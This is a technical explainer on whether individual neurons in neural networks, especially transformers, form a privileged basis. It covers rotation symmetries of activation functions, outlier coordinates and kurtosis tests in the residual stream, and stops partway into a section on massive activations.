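# Privileged bases in neural networks: testing whether individual neurons are special directions

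## Neurons as directions, and the question being tested

A privileged basis is a set of axes in a neural network's internal space that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. The term is used in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Many researchers in the field examine one neuron at a time, which makes sense only if a neuron's axis differs in some way from the other directions they could measure in the same layer.

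The habit of studying neurons one at a time is older than artificial networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to the neuron doctrine in biology, which holds that we can understand a nervous system through the responses of individual neurons and their part in larger circuits. The doctrine worked well in the study of vision, where Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges of one orientation. Researchers have since reported single units in language models that track sentiment, grammatical number or a particular programming language. Others study a whole layer at once and have found, for instance, a direction spread over many neurons that separates true statements from false ones. Neuroscientists have had much the same dispute about brains for decades, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially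 canonical axes in large language model representations*.

### Vectors, features and rotations

For each input, a layer of n neurons produces n numbers. Together they form the layer's activation vector, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Each neuron, or unit, gives the coordinate along one axis of this space. If the seventh neuron has the value 2.4, the point lies 2.4 along the seventh axis. These axes make up the model's native basis, the one in which the computer stores the activations.

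Most directions do not run along an axis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that a feature, meaning a property of the input such as the presence of a curve in an image, corresponds to a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". So there seems to be a gender direction, which can be used without finding a gender neuron.

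"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues lean towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem when testing whether neurons are special, because the definition assumes that features end up on neurons. A looser definition is safer here: a feature is a property of the input that some direction represents.

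A rotation exchanges the axes for another set of perpendicular axes. In symbols it is an orthogonal matrix O, a square matrix whose transpose is its inverse (OᵀO = I), and it turns an activation vector h into Oh. For any two activation vectors h and g,

|Oh − Og|² = (h − g)ᵀOᵀO(h − g) = |h − g|²,

so all distances stay as they were, and angles do too. The individual coordinates change. A direction that coincided with one axis has, after a random rotation, a component of roughly 1/√n of its length along each new axis, which for a layer of 1,280 neurons is about 3 percent. Activations after such a random rotation are in a rotated basis.

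Reordering the neurons is also an orthogonal change, but a trivial one, because it only relabels the axes. No one expects neuron 7 in one network to match neuron 7 in another.

### A network whose neurons mean nothing in particular

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use a very small network to show how a neuron can lack any meaning of its own. It has two layers of weights and no activation function:

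f(x) = W₂W₁x

The hidden layer's activations are W₁x. Now insert a rotation and its inverse between the two matrices:

f(x) = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x

Because O⁻¹O is the identity, the output for each input is unchanged, but the hidden activations are now OW₁x. Folding the rotation into the weights makes OW₁ the new first matrix and W₂O⁻¹ the new second one. The result is an ordinary two-layer linear network with different neurons.

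Suppose, for example, that two hidden neurons copy the two inputs, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is h₁ + 2h₂. A researcher who examined the first neuron would report that it tracks x₁. If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, the neurons become (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and (h₁ + h₂)/√2, and the output weights become −1/√2 and 3/√2. For the input (3, 1), the hidden values change from 3 and 1 to about 1.41 and 2.83, but the output is still 5. The same researcher would now report that the first neuron tracks the difference between the inputs. Both reports are true, and because the function is the same, no experiment on inputs and outputs could favour one over the other.

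Linear networks also allow changes of basis other than rotations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that one can multiply word embeddings by any invertible matrix M and cancel it with M⁻¹ in the weights that follow. Rotations are the useful special case for experiments because they mix the neurons while preserving lengths and angles.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes most of this freedom. This is an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we add a ReLU after the hidden layer in the example and feed in (1, 3). In the original network, both hidden values are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is 7. In the rotated network, the first neuron has the value −1.41, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the rotation no longer cancels and the output is 6.

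The arithmetic above shows only that a ReLU network computes something different when its axes are rotated. Concluding that single neurons must represent single features takes a further step, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* calls the "privileged basis" hypothesis, the idea that elementwise nonlinearities encourage functionally independent features to line up with neurons. Whether training places features on those axes has to be tested empirically.

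### Inside a transformer block

Large language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the argument from the nonlinearity covers some vectors and leaves out others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture as a series of blocks attached to the residual stream, a running vector that every block reads from and adds to through linear maps. There is one such vector for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A single block works like this:

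```
residual stream
   |
   |--> attention layer: linear map, mixing across tokens, linear map
   |<-- add the result to the residual stream
   |
   |--> MLP layer: linear map -> pre-activation
   |               -> nonlinearity -> post-activation -> linear map
   |<-- add the result to the residual stream
   |
next block
```

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a linear map, a nonlinearity and a second linear map. Its pre-activation is the vector just before the nonlinearity, and its post-activation is the vector just after. These vectors typically have four times as many coordinates as the residual stream. The "neurons" of a language model are usually the coordinates of the post-activation. Some researchers also use the word for coordinates of the residual stream, and the difference is important.

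No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, so rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Layer normalization, a rescaling step at the start of each layer, complicates this slightly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore list MLP activations among the vectors with a privileged basis and the residual stream among those without one. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) states the theoretical expectation that a coordinate of the residual stream should be no more likely to encode information than a random direction. This expectation is based only on the architecture, and training could still favour some axes that the architecture treats equally.

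Special axes do not guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, treats special axes as a precondition for a neuron to be meaningful, but notes that a network may still represent its features as combinations of neurons. One likely reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. In their 2022 toy models, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the network arranged them as the corners of a pentagon, so they could not each have their own axis. Larger layers have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, since each active feature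 looks a little like several others, but the interference is low when few features are active at once. A neuron in such a layer tends to be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

### Four claims that people run together

The statement that neurons are "privileged" can mean any of four things:

- The axes are special. Some measurable property of the network differs between the native basis and a rotated one.
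- A named cause made them special, for example the activation function or the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training).
- The axes recur across seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights and usually its data order, and the claim is that networks with different seeds end up with matching neurons, up to reordering.
- The axes carry interpretable content. A neuron's values follow some property that a person can name.

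Published definitions already mix these. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) defines a privileged basis as a collection of directions around which an activation function, or some other function, has caused anisotropy (unequal treatment of directions), so its definition includes a cause. De Varda and colleagues count an axis as privileged if it recurs across independently trained systems or if it lines up with an interpretable feature. They treat these as separate criteria, convergence and content. Researchers can assess convergence without any notion of meaning, but to assess content they need an outside target, such as a list of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical.

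One of the four claims can be true while another is false. In the linear example, the first hidden neuron copied x₁, which is about as interpretable as a neuron can be, yet its axis was exchangeable for any other. In a layer in superposition, the nonlinearity can make the axes special even though no one can describe what the neurons represent. ReLU makes the axes special in every training run, but it does not obviously force runs with different seeds to put the same features on them. A researcher can also find that a trained model favours its native basis without knowing why. Adam is one possible cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinates as special. Layer normalization and floating-point rounding are others, and a measurement on one trained model will not by itself distinguish between them.

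### Why the answer matters

If a layer's axes are arbitrary, reading single neurons reveals no more than reading random directions would, and only methods that search for directions or subspaces make sense. If the axes are special, there is a reason to analyze individual neurons. De Varda and colleagues argue that polysemanticity does not settle the matter against neurons. A neuron can respond to several things, and fall well short of a clean detector for one concept, but still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all the neurons would. The fair comparison for a neuron is such a random direction.

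The choice has practical consequences for circuit tracing, which tries to find the small set of internal parts behind a given behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier work had used the MLP's outputs, the vector after the second linear map, as the baseline for neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the post-activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the nonlinearity privileges the post-activation axes, while nothing privileges the output axes. That is plausible, but the two vectors also differ in length and are separated by a linear map, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the axes.

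Comparisons between networks depend on the answer as well. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, observe that the popular measures of similarity between two sets of activations all give the same value before and after a rotation. The Procrustes distance makes the reason visible. Let X and Y hold two networks' activations, one row per input and one column per neuron, after centring and rescaling. For layers of equal size, the distance is

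d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q ranges over all orthogonal matrices and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared entries. If Y is a rotated copy of X, some Q undoes the rotation and the distance is zero, even if no neuron in one network resembles any neuron in the other. Neuroscientists rely on measures of this family too, and Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, raise the obvious worry: these methods disregard what individual neurons respond to, and no one had established that it is irrelevant. If the axes are arbitrary, the invariance is a virtue, since it filters out a meaningless difference. Otherwise it discards part of what the networks have in common.

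### The tests, in order

Six kinds of test bear on the four claims, starting with one that needs no trained network at all.

1. Derive from a layer's equations which changes of basis leave the network's function intact.
2. Compare a trained model's activations in the native basis and in a rotated basis, using a statistic such as kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are.
3. Train the same model with Adam and with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, one that gives the same result whether one rotates before or after its update, and see whether the preference for the native axes depends on the choice.
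4. Move the activation function's special directions away from the neurons, or remove them, and check whether the activations move as well.
5. Rotate a layer of a trained network, freeze it, and retrain the later layers to find out whether they can compensate.
6. Match the neurons of networks with different seeds, and compare their agreement with a rotated baseline, the agreement that remains after one network's activations go into a rotated basis.

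## Deriving which changes of basis a layer permits

We can derive which changes of basis a layer permits from its equations. In the two-layer linear network, the next matrix could undo a rotation of the hidden layer. With an activation function, the next matrix receives the hidden values only after the function has acted on them, so it can undo a change of basis only if making that change before the function has the same effect as making some linear change after it.

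Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made this condition precise. Let σ be an elementwise activation function. An invertible matrix A is a permitted change of basis if there is an invertible matrix B such that

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x.

A acts on the pre-activation and B on the post-activation. If a network has the hidden layer σ(W₁x + b₁) followed by the matrix W₂, we can replace W₁ with AW₁, b₁ with Ab₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ without changing the output. The hidden layer becomes Bσ(W₁x + b₁), and the B⁻¹ in the next matrix cancels the B.

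The permitted matrices form a group, so multiplying two of them or inverting one gives another permitted matrix. Godfrey and colleagues call it the intertwiner group of the activation function.

### A rotation that no later layer can undo

A 45-degree rotation sends the vector (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). For x = (1, −1), it matters whether the rotation comes before or after the ReLU:

```
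rotate, then ReLU:   (1, -1)  ->  (1.41, 0)  ->  (1.41, 0)
ReLU, then rotate:   (1, -1)  ->  (1, 0)     ->  (0.71, 0.71)
```

So B cannot be the rotation itself, and no other matrix works either. ReLU maps both x and (1, 0) to (1, 0), so applying B afterward gives the same result for both. But if we rotate them before the ReLU, they end up at (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). B would have to send (1, 0) to both of these points, which no function can do. Later layers, however flexible, therefore cannot compensate on all inputs, because the rotated layer discards different information from the original one.

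### The group for ReLU

For ReLU, the permitted matrices are exactly those of the form A = PD, where P reorders the neurons and D multiplies each neuron by a positive number. Reordering only changes the labels. Scaling a neuron by 3, for example, scales its output by 3, since ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z), and the next layer can undo this by dividing by 3. In both cases B = A.

To show that nothing else works, Godfrey and colleagues differentiate both sides of the condition. Writing aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ for the entries of A and B, and σ′ for the slope of σ, this gives

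σ′((Ax)ᵢ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(xⱼ).

The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Each row i of A has some nonzero entry aᵢⱼ, since A is invertible. Hold xⱼ at a positive value, so that the right side equals the constant bᵢⱼ.
2. Suppose the row had another nonzero entry, aᵢₖ. By changing xₖ alone, we could push (Ax)ᵢ from positive to negative. The left side would drop from aᵢⱼ to 0 while the right side stayed the same, which is a contradiction. So each row has only one nonzero entry.
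3. These entries must lie in different columns, or A would not be invertible. A therefore reorders the neurons and rescales them.
4. A negative factor a would require max(0, ax) = b·max(0, x) for some b. At x = −1 the left side is positive and the right side is zero, so every factor is positive.

A 45-degree rotation has two nonzero entries in each row, so it fails at step 2. The only orthogonal matrices that pass every step are permutation matrices, which only reorder the neurons.

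Godfrey and colleagues also proved that this group determines the neuron axes. If every permitted matrix maps a finite set of directions onto itself, that set can contain only the axes, pointing either way. A direction with two or more nonzero coordinates cannot belong to the set, because stretching one of those neurons by different amounts produces infinitely many new directions. We could therefore work out the axes of a ReLU layer from its symmetries alone.

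### Other activation functions

The slope argument needs little more than a slope that changes somewhere, so it covers practically every elementwise function in use. The permitted matrices are always reorderings combined with rescalings, and the functions differ only in the factors they allow:

| Activation function | Permitted factors for each neuron |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix, including rotations |
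| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Any positive number |
| GELU, SiLU, logistic | Only 1 |
| Tanh, sine | 1 or −1 |
| Powers such as x² | Any nonzero number |

The entries for SiLU, tanh and sine come from *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which builds on Godfrey and colleagues' results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, credit the tanh case to Sussmann (1992). They also note that biases can allow slightly more changes of basis. The logistic function satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so a network can flip the sign of a logistic neuron if the next layer's bias absorbs the 1.

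GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, is defined as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. If a neuron could be rescaled by a factor λ, Φ(λx) would have to be a constant multiple of Φ(x). The factor λ must be positive, or one side would rise with x while the other fell. As x grows, both Φ(λx) and Φ(x) approach 1, so the constant is 1 and therefore λ = 1. For example, GELU(2) is about 1.95, more than double GELU(1), which is about 0.84. The departure from ReLU's behaviour is modest: for Gaussian inputs and a large λ, the root-mean-square gap between GELU(λx) and λ·GELU(x) approaches roughly 0.127λ.

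GELU's smaller symmetry group does not single out the axes as ReLU's does. Reordering the neurons preserves the set of axes, but it also preserves the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the symmetries alone do not distinguish the axes from the diagonal. The group still excludes every rotation that mixes neurons. Showing that the axes are the special directions in a GELU layer requires the equation itself, in which the function acts on one coordinate at a time.

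### Encouragement without a guarantee

Interpretability researchers usually mean more by "privileged" than that a layer lacks rotation symmetry. In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, breaks the symmetry between the basis directions and all others. This may encourage features to align with the basis directions, but they warn that it doesn't guarantee it.

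Computing a nonlinear function could encourage a layer's features to align with individual neurons. Two ReLU neurons can produce the absolute value of a feature x, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the neurons instead received x + y and −(x + y), where y is a second feature, their sum would be |x + y|. For x = 1 and y = −1 this is 0, and neither |x| nor |y| can be recovered from it. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six hidden neurons to output the absolute values of three features, each feature got its own pair of neurons, one for its positive values and one for its negative values.

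Superposition pulls the other way. Suppose a layer of two ReLU neurons has to record whether a text contains French, computer code or chess notation, and each of these is simply present or absent. Three features cannot each have their own neuron, but the layer can use a binary code:

| Feature present | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
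| Code | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Chess | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

If h₁ and h₂ are the post-activations, the next layer can recover French as ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), code as ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and chess as ReLU(h₂ − h₁). These formulas are correct as long as at most one feature is present. When code and chess occur together, their pre-activations cancel, so the next layer recovers neither.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If French, code and chess each occur independently in 1 percent of texts, two or more coincide in about 0.03 percent. A layer that gave French and code a neuron each could not represent chess, and would be wrong on the 1 percent of texts that contain it.

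In this encoding, neither neuron stands for a single feature. One responds to French and code, the other to French and chess. The axes are still special. Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees would put French and code exactly on the axes, but it would also move chess from (−1, 1) to (−1.41, 0). ReLU would turn that into (0, 0), the value for a text with none of the features, so the information about chess would be lost.

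The example is a simplified version of a code that Elhage and colleagues found in trained networks. They used ten features of decreasing importance and a ReLU layer of five neurons, and varied how often the features were active. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. Between roughly 20 and 50 percent, three features had their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two in the binary code. At 4 percent or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. These were the best solutions from 1,000 training runs at each setting, so they show what the layer can do, but a single run may not produce them.

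The derivation rules out rotations as a symmetry of a ReLU or GELU layer, but leaves open whether training puts features on the axes, and which ones. Godfrey and colleagues suggested only that the link between the ReLU group and the axes might justify studying single neurons.

The condition σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) must also hold for every possible x, but a real network receives only the inputs in its data. If a neuron's pre-activation is nearly always positive, ReLU passes it on unchanged, and a rotation among such neurons causes little error. In the toy networks whose hidden layer had a bias, training made all the biases positive and the neurons behaved linearly. The special axes derived from a layer's activation function can therefore have little effect on how the trained layer behaves.

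The derivation does not account for training, which can favor some versions of a network over others that compute the same function. Weight decay, for example, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which changes when the network is rescaled but not when it is rotated.

### Part by part through a transformer

#### MLP layers

In an MLP layer with GELU, as in GPT-2 and BERT, the only permitted changes of basis are reorderings of the neurons. This applies to both the pre-activation and the post-activation, because the condition relates the two.

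LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma use gated MLP layers instead. The SwiGLU version computes two vectors from its input x and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, which the symbol ⊙ denotes:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

A third matrix, W_down, maps h back to the residual stream. Multiplying any row of W_up by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of W_down by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. The permitted changes are therefore reorderings and all nonzero rescalings, as Li and colleagues show. Rescaling the gate does not work because, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, SiLU(cz) is not c·SiLU(z).

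SwiGLU's hidden layer still does not permit rotations. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary linear projections for this reason, and notes that the reordering symmetry also holds for the gated variants GLU, GeGLU and ReGLU. So a SwiGLU neuron has a special axis but no preferred sign. If it takes large positive values on French text, an equivalent network exists in which it takes large negative values on the same text.

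#### Attention heads

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines the attention weight from the first token to the second. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, and an output matrix maps the result to the residual stream.

No elementwise function acts on the queries, keys or values. If we multiply every query q by an invertible matrix M and every key k by the inverse transpose M⁻ᵀ, the scores do not change:

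(Mq)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = qᵀk.

Likewise, the output matrix can undo any invertible change to the values. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes both cancellations and adds that we can also reorder whole heads. But we generally can't mix coordinates from different heads, because each head averages over tokens with its own attention weights. The architecture therefore makes the division into heads special, but not the choice of axes within a head.

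Rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common way to encode word order, takes the coordinates of queries and keys in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), this restricts which rotations of the basis are permitted for queries and keys, but does not affect the values.

A layer that uses RoPE permits a change of basis only if the change commutes with RoPE's rotations. When each pair of coordinates rotates at a different rate, the change can rotate and scale within a pair but cannot mix pairs. RoPE therefore makes the plane of each pair special, but not any single axis. A researcher who finds structure in the queries of such a model would need to check whether it follows individual coordinates or only the pairs.

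Each coordinate of an attention pattern, however, belongs to a particular token, so Elhage and colleagues list attention patterns among the vectors with a privileged basis.

#### The residual stream

Only linear maps and normalization steps touch the residual stream, so everything depends on the normalization. RMSNorm divides a vector h by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain γᵢ:

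hᵢ → γᵢhᵢ / rms(h)

The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The gains restrict which rotations are permitted, because each gain scales its own axis. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are left in place and no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer, the only permitted rotations are reorderings and sign flips. Sweeney found no two coordinates with matching gains in every layer in any of five public models.

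But the gains feed directly into linear maps, so we can multiply them into the weights of those maps. Without the gains, RMSNorm treats all directions alike, so it again permits every rotation. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for making language models more efficient to run, rotate the residual stream this way. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) also applies an arbitrary rotation to the residual stream in Llama blocks, but it only reorders the SwiGLU neurons.

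LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the vector's component along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1), which is a special direction but not a neuron's axis. Sweeney shows that LayerNorm with its gains in place permits reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs at once, but not flipping signs separately. In a numerical check, permitted changes to seven models moved their logits (the raw scores for each output) by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2 moved its logits by 105.8. The restriction again depends on how the model stores its weights, because Elhage and colleagues explain that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, which neighbouring matrices can absorb along with the gains.

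The axes of the residual stream are therefore arbitrary for the function a transformer computes, under either kind of normalization. But training adjusts the weights in their stored form, where each gain belongs to one coordinate, so normalization could still favour the axes during training. Elhage and colleagues did find special coordinates in the residual stream of trained models, but they ruled out layer normalization as the cause and tentatively attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer.

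The table below gives the predictions from the architecture alone. Where the entry is "no", any special axes in a trained model would have to come from training.

| Part of the transformer | Permitted changes of basis | Special axes predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling | Yes |
| MLP hidden layer with GELU | Reordering | Yes |
| MLP hidden layer with SwiGLU | Reordering, any nonzero rescaling | Yes, with arbitrary signs |
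| Attention pattern | None, since each coordinate is a token | Yes |
| Queries and keys, no RoPE | Any invertible matrix within a head | No |
| Queries and keys, with RoPE | Rotation and stretching within each pair of coordinates | No, but special planes |
| Values | Any invertible matrix within a head | No |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | All rotations, once the weights absorb the gains | No |
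| Residual stream with LayerNorm | All rotations, once the weights absorb the gains and the mean subtraction | No |

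## Measuring whether a trained model favours its own coordinates

The residual stream is the best place to look for special axes that come from training, because the architecture gives no reason to expect any there. A difference between the native basis and a rotated one would be harder to interpret in an MLP layer, since the nonlinearity could cause it.

### Outliers in a few coordinates

An early sign of special axes came from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to save memory by running language models with 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. The simplest method scales a whole set of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds. One very large number makes the rounding too coarse for the others. If the largest value is 60, the steps are about 0.47 apart, and everything within about 0.24 of zero rounds to zero.

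Dettmers and colleagues repeatedly found values in the same coordinates that were up to 20 times larger than those in other coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 percent or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for seven random coordinates.

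They also reported that outliers spread to every layer quite suddenly at around 6.7 billion parameters. Newer models do not seem to show this jump. In *outlier features*, a personal research note, arb8020 repeated the measurement on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the average outlier coordinate affected 30 to 35 percent of the layers at every size.

Interpretability researchers found it strange that the outliers sat on single coordinates, because a large feature pointing in a random direction would add only a little to each coordinate. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues looked for what was breaking the symmetry, which required a better measure than a count of values above 6.

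### Why random directions give a kurtosis of 3

A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, and its meaning changes if all the activations double. Kurtosis needs no threshold and does not depend on scale. For one token's activation vector h, with n coordinates and mean μ, it is

K(h) = (1/n) Σ(hᵢ − μ)⁴ / [(1/n) Σ(hᵢ − μ)²]².

The fourth power gives extreme coordinates a very large weight. Elhage and colleagues compute K across the coordinates of a single token's vector and then average over many tokens. They argue that the result should be 3 if no axis is special:

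1. Without special axes, each feature should point in a random direction. We can draw a random direction by sampling n independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1. This works because a Gaussian cloud with equal variance on every axis looks the same after any rotation.
2. Each coordinate of a feature's direction is therefore close to a Gaussian number with standard deviation 1/√n.
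3. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength s. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so each coordinate is Gaussian with variance (s₁² + s₂² + …)/n.
4. That variance is the same for every coordinate. The n coordinates of one vector thus behave like n draws from one Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3.

The argument holds even if only one feature is active, or if one is far stronger than the rest.

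Now take a vector with 1,280 coordinates, of which 1,279 are Gaussian with unit variance and one has the value 20. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore:

```
mean square:        (1,279 × 1 + 20²) / 1,280  ≈  1.312
mean fourth power:  (1,279 × 3 + 20⁴) / 1,280  ≈  128
kurtosis:           128 / 1.312²               ≈  74
```

The single spike accounts for almost 98 percent of the sum of fourth powers. After a random rotation, it contributes only about 20/√1,280 ≈ 0.56 to each coordinate, either positive or negative. The vector's length is unchanged, but no coordinate stands out, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

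This would happen to any vector, since a random rotation points it in a random direction. The value in the rotated basis is therefore mainly a check on the calculation, and the evidence is how far the value in the native basis departs from it. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives a related result for excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. Under the assumptions of its lemma, thoroughly mixing d coordinates shrinks the excess by a factor of order 1/d.

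High kurtosis values are harder to compare between models, because the maximum grows with the width of the layer. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed that for one spike plus Gaussian noise, the kurtosis is roughly n − 4 when the spike is as large as the number of coordinates n. In the GPT-2-style models they trained, the kurtosis at the first token was 313.8 with 512 coordinates and 1,656.5 with 2,048. It rose about fivefold, but only from 61 to 81 percent of the width.

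### Ruling out causes one at a time

Elhage and colleagues tested a transformer with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at some point, and the number grew with depth. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation, so the model favoured its native basis.

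#### Layer normalization

Elhage and colleagues removed the basis dependence of LayerNorm by training a model with a form of RMSNorm that applies a single gain to all coordinates and so treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were equally or slightly more heavy-tailed. The basis dependence of LayerNorm was therefore not needed to produce the outliers.

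Later experiments agree that normalization's treatment of individual axes does not explain the outliers, though normalization evidently influences how large they become. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of normalization and found outliers with all of them. Kurtosis was highest for a version with no learned gains at all. (Their kurtosis is a different quantity, computed from each neuron's root mean square over many inputs. It ranges from 1, when all neurons are equally large, to the number of neurons.) Kaul and colleagues replaced separate gains with a single one and saw kurtosis fall from 230 to 140, which is still very high. Removing the standard normalization layers altogether had a much larger effect, with He, Noci and colleagues measuring values of at most about 20.

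#### Floating-point rounding

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that the cause was limited numerical precision. Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. In the usual 16-bit formats, 1,000 plus 0.1 rounds to 1,000. A model might therefore do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates.

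If the trained model relied on its original basis, rotating it should increase its loss. Elhage and colleagues tested this on the model with the modified normalization by multiplying a random rotation into every matrix that reads from the residual stream, and its inverse into every matrix that writes to it. On average the rotation increased the loss, but by a tiny amount compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats, and by much less than the variation between random seeds. The trained model therefore works essentially as well in another basis.

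That left the possibility that rounding matters during training, when it affects the gradients. To check, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in from the start:

```
Baseline
  stream ----------> layer 1 ----------> stream ----------> layer 2

Shared rotation (one R throughout)
  stream --- R ----> layer 1 --- Rᵀ ---> stream --- R ----> layer 2

Independent rotations (a new one each time)
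  stream --- R₁ ---> layer 1 --- R₂ ---> stream --- R₃ ---> layer 2
```

Each rotation is next to an ordinary weight matrix that could learn to undo it, so all three designs can express the same functions. The rotations only separate the coordinates of the stream from the coordinates in which the layers compute. Both new models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline.

| Model | Where the activations are measured | Kurtosis |
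|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Residual stream | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | Residual stream | Almost exactly 3 |
| Shared rotation | Input to the layers, after R | About as high as the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Residual stream | Almost exactly 3 |
| Independent rotations | Input to the layers, after each rotation | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

With the shared rotation, the heavy tails appeared along the axes in which the weight matrices receive their inputs. They disappeared from the axes of the residual stream, where the model adds up the outputs of all its layers. If the model needed separate coordinates to add accurately, the outliers should have stayed on the stream's axes. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong but not conclusive evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

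When independent rotations give every layer its own axes, each layer seems to produce only a slight preference for them. Large outliers appear when all the layers share the same axes and their small effects build on one another.

#### Adam, provisionally

Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it favours the axes in which the model stores its weights. In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared on those same axes.

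Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because they had excluded the other obvious causes and it was the strongest basis-dependent operation left. But all their experiments changed the model and kept the optimizer, so they could not exclude a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Replacing Adam, for instance with plain stochastic gradient descent, is a more direct test.

### Tokens with extreme values

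An average over tokens can hide large differences between them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times its layer's median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them in a layer's output, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

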